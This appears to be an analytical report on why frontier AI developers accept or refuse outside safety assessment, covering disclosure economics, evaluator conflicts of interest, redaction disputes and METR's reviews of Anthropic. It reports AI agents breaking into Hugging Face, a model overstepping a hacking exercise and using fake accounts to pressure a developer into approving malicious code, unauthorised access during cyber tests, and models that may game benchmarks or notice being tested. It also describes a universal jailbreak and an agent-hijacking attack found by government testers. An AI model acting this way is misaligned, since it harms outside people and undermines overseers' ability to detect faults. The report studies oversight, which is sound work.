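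A developer with no product has no customers to reassure. Brundage and colleagues give Safe Superintelligence as an example of a company that market pressure may not reach, and its absence from CAISI's announcements is consistent with that. Its absence also casts some doubt on whether a safety mission is enough to make a company invite assessors, since its founders set it up specifically to build superintelligence safely. But FLI did not rate the company, and absence from one agency's list is weak evidence.

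Anthropic provides a better test of whether a developer's mission explains its openness to assessors, because its behaviour changed while its mission did not. FLI found only one outside tester for Anthropic's spring model, Claude Opus 4.7, but by October METR had employee-like access. Amodei says he changed his mind about the pace of development because AI had begun to speed up its own improvement and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He calls embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments".

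Letting assessors in could also help a developer prove that it has kept an agreement to slow down. Several companies might each be willing to slow down if the others did, but none would accept a competitor's press release as proof. An assessor inside the company could supply that proof. A developer with no interest in such an agreement gains nothing from this, and even a willing one gains little until its rivals admit assessors too.

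Founder control should make refusal easier. Zuckerberg and Musk each have enough votes to overrule other shareholders, so neither has to admit assessors to please investors. xAI fits this expectation, having named no independent evaluator for Grok 4.1, but Meta again does not. Perhaps founder control makes a company less predictable, since one person can quickly reverse its policy. The same week that Musk backed Amodei's plan, he proposed that the leading American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" let rivals test their models before release.

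Musk's proposal would be the worst arrangement for trade secrets, because a developer's assessor would be its competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people think a larger version is unlikely because the top companies compete so fiercely.

Legal exposure gives a developer reason to collect evidence of care but also reason to avoid creating evidence of fault, so by itself it does little to predict which developers accept assessment. The large American developers face plenty of potential plaintiffs and accept the most assessment, while Mistral, which operates under the EU's demanding rules, has no public record of outside tests. Legal exposure may better explain when a company lets assessors in. After an incident, the bad news is already public, so an outside report adds less embarrassment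 than it would have before, and it may help show that the company took the matter seriously. OpenAI's cooperation with METR after the Hugging Face incident fits this explanation.

A developer's nearness to the frontier is probably the best single predictor of how much outside assessment it accepts. The three companies that accept the most are also among the strongest developers, and Amodei argues that a leader can do more than a follower to pull others towards good practice. Leaders also have the most money and attract the most attention from legislators. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral differ from those three companies in nationality, wealth and willingness to publish model weights, as well as in capability. With about ten companies to compare and at least six possible explanations, nobody can say with much confidence which difference matters most.

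### Are developers buying off regulators or burdening rivals?

Sceptics suspect that companies accept assessors to avoid something worse. Ough suggests that Amodei's promise could last because it might help the companies avoid legislation. The promise came in the same week as the loudest calls yet for the US government to step in. Later that month six AI companies, including Meta and xAI as well as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

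A developer gives up little by making a voluntary promise if doing so removes the demand for a compulsory one. It is less clear how much demand there was. Curi reported a general consensus in mid-September that swift action from Washington was unlikely, and a White House official told her publication that worried companies had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". The accord might even bring binding rules closer, since Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Anthropic had also worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports before the September panic. The desire to avoid regulation explains the accord better than it explains Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for laws that would bind them.

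Support for such laws raises a different suspicion, that the leaders want to make things harder for their competitors. A company that already follows a rule has nothing more to do when it becomes law, while its competitors have to find the staff, money and time to comply. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei has openly asked governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

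Compulsory assessment would be a poor way to burden the rivals that matter most. A fee of a few hundred thousand dollars is trivial for Google or OpenAI, and OpenAI supports the House bill. The staff time and delay would hurt a start-up more, but Anthropic's proposal has thresholds, based at first on computing power, meant to confine the obligations to developers of potentially catastrophic models. The Decoder reports that the proposal also includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that no company can choose a lenient one. A company that wanted only to burden others would be unlikely to give up choosing its own assessor. Karpf's point about the lead is harder to dismiss, because a general slowdown would benefit whichever developer was ahead when it began.

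Companies can also want regulation for reasons that are selfish but harmless. American aviation leaders pushed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aircraft would never reach their full commercial potential without federal action on safety. An AI company might make the same calculation while also sincerely worrying about the risks.

How a company uses its power over assessors is better evidence of its motives than its announcements are. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. That is some evidence of good faith, though a company with less good faith could have signed the same contract.

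### The case for staying out

Developers that do not accept outside assessment have published little about their reasons, so the best arguments for their position come from other people, some of whom favour assessment.

One reason for a developer to decline outside assessment is that the methods are immature. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Companies also seldom make claims about risk in a form that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A developer could reasonably argue that an audit under these conditions would reassure people about something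 nobody knows how to measure.

The argument doesn't justify refusing all outside assessment. It is strong for loss of control but much weaker for questions assessors can test now, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or whether the company's network is secure. Cotra also argues against secrecy. She wants more of the evidence in the open because she thinks the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement.

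Security is a more practical objection, because every assessor with confidential data is another place it could be stolen from. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

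This security risk depends on the kind of access. A tester who queries a model through an interface holds little worth stealing, and an evaluator working on site can use the company's machines and take nothing away. Security is therefore a good reason not to send model weights to a small non-profit, but a poor reason to refuse all assessment, particularly for a developer that has already published its weights.

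### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Doubts about the evaluators became a political fight in September 2026. After Amodei and others called for slower development, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the regulations preferred by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" could handicap the United States. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) traces the hostility to the administration's fear of falling behind China. Effective altruism has helped to fund and shape parts of the AI safety movement, and its money has also reached developers. A funder linked to effective altruism reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

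*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, called METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator, objected to its chief executive's past support for open borders, and compared AI safety experts to what it calls the censorship industry of the social media era. An opinion about immigration has no obvious bearing on whether METR measures a model's abilities correctly. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replies that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to oppose regulation were amplifying such attacks. Even if Johnston is right, that doesn't show that the evaluators are independent.

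The more serious charge is that assessors have personal ties to developers. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

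That answer covers money and timing but not personal ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for accountants, that it has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, which many organisations would not have done, but the conflict of interest remains.

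*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extended the criticism in November to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose twelve members include METR. The post describes people moving between evaluators, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism. The chief executive of one organisation, Guidelight, had run an AI programme at a philanthropic fund and advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

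Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the employment check in the Forum's AEF-1 standard misses evaluators' recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Omitting job offers is hard to defend, because almost any profession would see a conflict of interest in negotiating a salary with the company one is judging. Another gap is that evaluators may hope to be invited back, which would be difficult for any standard to fix while developers choose their own assessors.

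Critics of effective altruism expect evaluators to exaggerate the dangers of AI, while critics of evaluators' personal ties to developers expect them to go easy on their friends. Either possibility would discourage a developer from letting assessors in, because a hostile evaluator would produce damaging findings, and sceptical customers and officials would ignore a friendly evaluator's findings. A company that depends on the Trump administration's goodwill might avoid METR for political reasons alone.

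Some of these ties come with the expertise. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that the companies' former employees are well suited to evaluating models. Large commercial firms such as Accenture and the defence contractor Booz Allen may have fewer links to effective altruism, but they rely on fees from big clients. Government testers don't rely on those fees, but they have political interests. A developer that distrusts METR therefore has reason to choose a different assessor, or several with different loyalties, but not to go without one.

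## Why does refusing an assessment not expose a poorly run developer?

Refusing assessment exposes a poorly run developer much less than one might expect. Customers could reasonably suspect that a developer that turns every assessor away has something to hide. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that such suspicion can be enough to make almost every firm reveal its quality, without any law requiring it. But their result depends on conditions that frontier AI does not meet.

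### The unravelling result

Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their products at no cost and buyers pay more for better ones. The seller with the best product will reveal its quality, because buyers would otherwise assume it was average. Buyers then think less of the sellers that are still silent, so the second-best reveals its quality too. This continues down to the worst seller, which buyers recognise by its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

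In a simple example, three developers' safety is worth 90, 60 and 30 to buyers. The buyers know these figures but not which developer each belongs to. They pay a developer that publishes an audit what its safety is worth, and they pay each of the others the average for those that don't publish. With no audits, each developer would earn 60. If audits are free, the best developer publishes one and earns 90. The average for the other two falls to 45, so the middle developer publishes as well and earns 60. The worst then earns 30 whether or not it publishes.

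Now suppose an audit costs 20. The best developer still publishes, since it nets 70 by publishing and would get only 60 by staying silent. The middle developer would net 40 by publishing but gets 45 by staying silent, so it doesn't publish. The worst developer now also gets 45, which is 15 more than its safety is worth.

| Cost of an audit | Who publishes | What the worst developer earns |
|---|---|---|
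| Below 15 | The best and the middle developer | 30 |
| Between 15 and 30 | Only the best | 45 |
| Above 30 | Nobody | 60 |

In the middle row, when a developer refuses assessment, buyers learn only that it is not the best. They can't tell a fairly careful company that finds audits too expensive from a dangerous one. The industry today looks a little like this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept far more assessment than most of their rivals, although nobody has measured whether they are the safest.

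The middle developer's silence is not necessarily bad, because its audit would cost 20 and would only move 15 from the worst developer to itself. According to *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the field by Dranove and Jin (2010), the economist Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that compulsory disclosure is wasteful when cost is the only reason for silence. That is a serious objection to compulsory audits in markets where quality is fixed and poor quality harms only buyers. It is much weaker for AI, where an audit might lead a developer to improve and an accident could hurt people other than buyers.

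### Why the conditions fail for frontier AI

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unravelling, and most of them look doubtful for frontier AI. The most obviously doubtful is that disclosure costs nothing, because a developer can lose far more from delay and lost secrets than it pays for the audit.

These drawbacks may even be greatest for the most advanced developers. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning benefits the company by helping others protect themselves, but a rival may take it as a sign that the company has made progress and speed up. Suppose the warning is worth 10 to the company, and an advanced company would lose 8 if the rival sped up, while a less advanced one would lose only 4. If the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, the expected losses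 are 4 and 2. The advanced company therefore issues the warning only if preparing it costs less than 6, compared with 8 for the less advanced one.

So if two companies have the same evidence of danger, the one with the more valuable lead is more likely to keep quiet. Ding's model covers warnings rather than audits, but an audit report that described a new capability could have the same effect. Whether rivals react this way is uncertain. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, but public records can't establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

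Unravelling also requires buyers to notice when a developer publishes no audit and to assume the worst. Suppose half the buyers in the invented example assume that any developer without a published audit is worth the overall average of 60. Even if audits are free, the worst developer now earns 45 on average instead of 30. The middle developer has less to gain from publishing, so it will publish only if an audit costs less than 7.5. Buyers' inattention can therefore keep a decent developer silent at an audit price that would deter no one if all buyers were alert.

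Customers who do notice an audit may not understand it. Dranove and Jin describe research on General Motors employees, who responded to overall ratings of their health plans but not to specific measures of quality. A report on whether a model sabotages research when nothing indicates that it is being monitored is much harder to interpret than a health plan's vaccination rate.

Buyers must also be able to compare results. Suppose they recognise only the phrase "independently tested", and a superficial test that justifies it costs 2. All three developers could buy that test to avoid suspicion. Buyers would then learn nothing from the phrase and would again pay each developer 60. Customers of the imaginary companies Alder and Birch were in this position, and real customers often are too. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation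 or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

Even perfect reports might not produce a single ranking of developers. One company may guard its model weights well but have weak safeguards against misuse, while another has the opposite problem. Unravelling starts with the best firm, but buyers could disagree about which firm that is.

Buyers have no reason to assume the worst of a developer that stays silent, because it may not know how safe its own models are. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (2024), Asseyer and Weksler model a certifier that wants to maximise its profit. They find that it does best when only some sellers learn their quality, which leaves the market partly informed. A regulator seeking maximum transparency would choose a less precise certificate, because more sellers would apply for it and buyers would become more suspicious of those that stayed silent.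 If that holds for AI, a modest audit that most developers accept could give the public more information than an excellent one that only the leaders would accept.

The people an AI accident would harm are often not the developer's customers. A bank that licenses a model cares whether it leaks account details, but has little commercial reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen. Suppose buyers in the invented example care about only a third of the differences in safety, so that the three developers are worth 70, 60 and 50 to them. The best developer now gains only 10 by revealing its quality. If an audit costs 20, no developer publishes one, even though the developers differ as much as before in the danger they pose to the public.

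Finally, a careful developer may have reason not to advertise its safety. Cigarette makers kept quiet about the long-term harm of smoking even when their own brands were less harmful than others. Dranove and Jin attribute this to the effect on demand for the whole industry. An AI company that advertises that it is less likely than its rivals to cause a catastrophe also reminds customers that a catastrophe is possible. This is probably a minor obstacle, since Anthropic often talks about such dangers and still sells a great deal.

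### Do firms reveal their quality in other markets?

Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, come unusually close to the conditions of the theory. Since October 2011, before each routine hygiene check, inspectors have asked the manager whether to post a grade from A to D online. Posting is free, and a determined diner can work out a missing grade from the list of violations on the county's website. Yet Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Of the restaurants that declined, 49% would have received an A.

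Among restaurants with an A, those that only just earned it were more likely to post it than those with the cleanest records. After testing several explanations, Bederson and colleagues favour countersignalling, in which a seller with a strong reputation shows confidence by not proving its quality, while a middling one is eager to stand out. Some restaurants may not have posted their grade for more ordinary reasons, such as the owner being out when the inspector called. Countersignalling does not seem common among AI developers, since the highest-rated companies also accept the most assessment.

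Salad dressing provides a cleaner test of whether buyers penalise producers for not disclosing information. Before US law required nutrition labels in the 1990s, many producers of high-fat dressings left the fat content off the bottle. Dranove and Jin report that fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and that the fattiest lost a significant share of their sales once producers had to print the figure. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the new labels should not have reduced those sales.

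Health insurers could also disclose their quality credibly, through an independent body that collected the data, but only about half of the health maintenance organisations in the United States used it voluntarily. Some submitted their data and then told the body not to publish their results, so the cost of collecting the data cannot have been the main obstacle. Plans that allowed publication were better on average, but a customer who avoided all the others would have missed some good ones.

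Customers gave insurers little reason to be open. Dranove and Jin cite an estimate that published ratings led only 0.7% of retired US federal employees to change their health plan. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person who switched, but only $1.11 averaged over everyone.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people trust silence too much even when they have nothing else to think about. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had one player, the sender, decide whether to reveal private information to another, the receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would react. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. AI customers seldom get such feedback, because safety failures may be rare, happen years later, or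 harm someone else.

Buyers do respond when information is simple and easy to see. For *Digitizing Disclosure* (2018), Dai and Luca worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that after Los Angeles introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998, inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene.

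Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, which officials and commentators around the world cited to argue for restaurant grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed that this finding is unreliable. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, and applying the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading produced the same "effect". Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so there is still decent evidence that clear grades change what customers do, but the most famous evidence that they also protect health is wrong.

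### Do careless developers drive out careful ones?

If developers can refuse assessment without penalty, careful developers may be worse off for their care. George Akerlof described this danger in 1970 using the market for "lemons", an American term for bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, so they withdraw. The average quality then falls, and the price falls with it.

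Suppose the three developers from the earlier example are not audited, and staying in business at their present levels of safety costs them 70, 50 and 10. If buyers could see safety, all three would make a profit. Because buyers can't, each developer earns 60, and the best loses 10. If it leaves, the price drops to 45, and the middle developer starts to lose money too. Once that developer leaves, only the worst remains, earning 30 and making a profit of 20. The result would be similar if the better developers stayed in business but cut their safety spending until they resembled the worst.

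Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier AI markets are prone to this problem without credible audits, because careful developers pay more for safety while "less cautious actors can make similar claims at lower expense". Less cautious developers can plainly make similar claims, as Alder and Birch show, but that doesn't settle whether careful developers lose as a result.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how buyers behave in such a market. They gave 330 people 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a skin mark was cancerous. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

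People who received no information about the systems learned very little. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, so they used AI too little in the good market and too much in the bad ones. The buyers in Akerlof's model would have abandoned the worst market, but these buyers kept it going, which benefits careless suppliers.

A rough quality label showed each system's accuracy score, although a third of the lemons also had high scores. With three lemons in the pool, participants who saw the label got about one more answer right in every ten. The gain was slightly smaller with six lemons, and there was no clear gain with nine. Another group faced nine lemons with full information, so its members could always find the good system and avoid the bad ones. They still handed over only 58% of their decisions, fewer than the good system's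 quality warranted.

The experiment can't show careful firms being driven out, because the prices were fixed and there were no real sellers. It probably also overstates how well real buyers judge developers, because participants found out after every decision whether the answer had been right, whereas a company that licenses a model may never learn how well the developer guards its weights.

Anthropic has the highest safety rating from the Future of Life Institute and is also one of the most successful companies in the field, so the strong claim that careful developers lose to careless ones does not fit the industry so far. Customers learn from daily use whether a model writes good code, and they choose largely on that basis. Dranove and Jin note that experience and brands often substitute for formal disclosure, but that experience is of limited use when people rarely buy a product or can't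 trace a failure to its cause. When customers choose this way, developers can profit well from everyday reliability but earn nothing from precautions against a rare disaster.

A weaker form of the claim is more plausible, in which careful developers survive but spend less on precautions nobody can see. A lemons problem would lead developers to weaken their pause commitments, as Google DeepMind and Meta have done. But so would a race to build the best model, even if every customer could see exactly how safe each developer was.

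## Does accepting assessment mean that risks are found and fixed?

Accepting assessment does not ensure that outsiders find a developer's most serious risks, or that the developer fixes the ones they do find. Outside testers have found faults that companies then fixed, in one case within a working day. But companies have published no specific fix for most of the significant risks that outsiders have reported. METR has twice agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low while calling the company's evidence for that conclusion inadequate.

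### How often do developers respond in public?

The broadest count of findings from third-party evaluations is in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026.

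Most of those findings did not point to a hazard that a particular company could act on. The team kept 211 that were adverse, empirical, about an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' published safety frameworks. These findings are harder for the industry to dismiss because it wrote the standard itself.

Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance. For each of these, the team looked for a "specific and proportionate" response from the company. They defined this as a specific mitigation (such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access) that the company had documented publicly and with explicit attribution. They found such a response to 25 of the 179 findings and none to the other 154, or 86%.

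Governments also did little about the adverse findings. The Belfer Center team found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

A company may have fixed a problem without responding publicly to the finding. If it retrained a model and announced only that it had "improved safeguards", the finding would still count among the 154. It may also have good reason to keep a repair quiet, because explaining how it blocked an attack can help the next attacker. Or it may have withdrawn the model, or solved the problem in a later one without mentioning who reported it.

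Still, for companies to have fixed even half of the 179 significant findings, they would have to have fixed 65 of the 154 that have no documented response, or about two in five, without saying so. That is quite possible, but outsiders can't check it. The 25 documented responses may not all be fixes either, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

The 86% figure is weaker evidence about the value of accepting assessment, because it covers academics, who can test a public model without anyone's permission, as well as evaluators whom the company invited. A developer might respond much better to a tester it has chosen and briefed than to a critical paper it first hears about from a journalist, and the overall rate doesn't show whether this is so.

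### Repairs that followed outside testing

Government testing has sometimes led developers to fix security flaws. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

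Anthropic published a similar account the same month, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards on many subjects, and Anthropic said it had restructured those safeguards instead of only blocking that method. Both companies were reporting on themselves and had reason to pick their best examples, but the faults they described were specific and the repairs plausible. More recently, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

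It is harder to tell whether a company has fixed a model's own bad behaviour than whether it has fixed a security hole, which engineers can test by repeating the attack. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

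Anthropic studied the runs and published its findings in October, alongside a separate report from the institute. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that the company and the institute disagree about why. Improved training may have made the models safer, or they may have been more aware of being tested, in which case the fault is still there and has become harder to find.

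The only undisputed change is to the institute's own procedure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

A developer sometimes finds a fault simply by preparing files for an assessor. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

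The same case shows that testing can do harm. One outside partner had built all the evaluations in which the four incidents occurred. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. More evaluations run this carelessly would have caused more incidents.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic accepts about as much outside assessment as any developer, so it is a good test of whether being assessed means being well assured. In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

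Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. It says, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent or limit catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong, such as that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, or notice tests more often, than the company believes.

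Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it introduced employee-like access, so they did not have free access to the company's records. On the assurance scale, a review like this could support only limited confidence.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring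 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the reason, which is especially important because a low rating that depends on limited capabilities lasts only as long as the limits do. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At any of those speeds, a judgement about July's models is a poor guide to the following summer's.

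METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict once before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February report, which put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low". METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

That review also produced a routine correction. Anthropic had surveyed users of its model and, in summarising the results, had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, though it considered the survey weak evidence anyway because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Outsiders could hardly have found the mistake without access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, for related work, METR had seen a draft of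 Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from a public report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

Even access this deep does not guarantee that someone will notice a fault in time. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. According to ai.rud.is, this led the company to revise its past assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour as well as against it, because a developer that hid such a gap would look safer than Anthropic does.

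### Who decides what assessors may publish?

In September, Amodei promised to embed evaluators and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for such arrangements.

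The companies were less generous in private negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators working on site would take trade secrets to rivals. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

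Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

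If Anthropic can refuse to approve a new evaluator's report, that evaluator does not yet have the freedom Amodei described, even if the arrangement is temporary. OpenAI's terms are closer to its promise, but a right to disclose only large cuts is limited, because deleting one number can matter more than deleting ten pages. Anthropic handles this better with METR, which has the right to flag findings that depend on redacted material.

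Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work inside the company and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

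How much a power to redact matters depends on the subject being assessed. In its *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies, METR could state that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But in its assessment of research speed at Anthropic, most of the best evidence was redacted. This is likely to happen again because, as one source told Reuters, what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. For example, how fast a developer's models are improving is a measure of danger, but it is also something a rival would like to know.

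Redaction is most harmful when the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the material Anthropic removed had "multiple plausible interpretations". Other outside experts might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot examine it.

The precautions under discussion in October would have drawbacks. One was to have company staff observe the evaluators at work. That might stop leaks, but an engineer may be less frank about a skipped safety check with a colleague in the room. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. That would make it harder to compare developers, and comparison gave METR's four-company report much of its value.

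### The investigation and the dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI allowed an unusual kind of assessment after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated with the company's cooperation and could study the agents' behaviour and reasoning. But OpenAI could refuse such access after another incident, and it normally removes confidential details before publication.

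The work did reach people with the power to act when METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He argued that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Without outside investigators, the senators would have relied much more on OpenAI's own account.

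Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

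The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. The researchers may well have broken a legitimate OpenAI rule, since a company that shares secrets with evaluators has to control how its staff pass them on. The effect on other employees could be much the same either way. Employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, one of them reportedly over contact with an evaluator, will probably hesitate to volunteer a concern in an interview. Evaluators could then learn less even if the developer kept every formal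 promise of access.

A clear written rule about what staff may tell an assessor would protect both sides. It would be most useful if staff could rely on it without first asking a manager, who may be responsible for the problem.

### Assessors who depend on the company they assess

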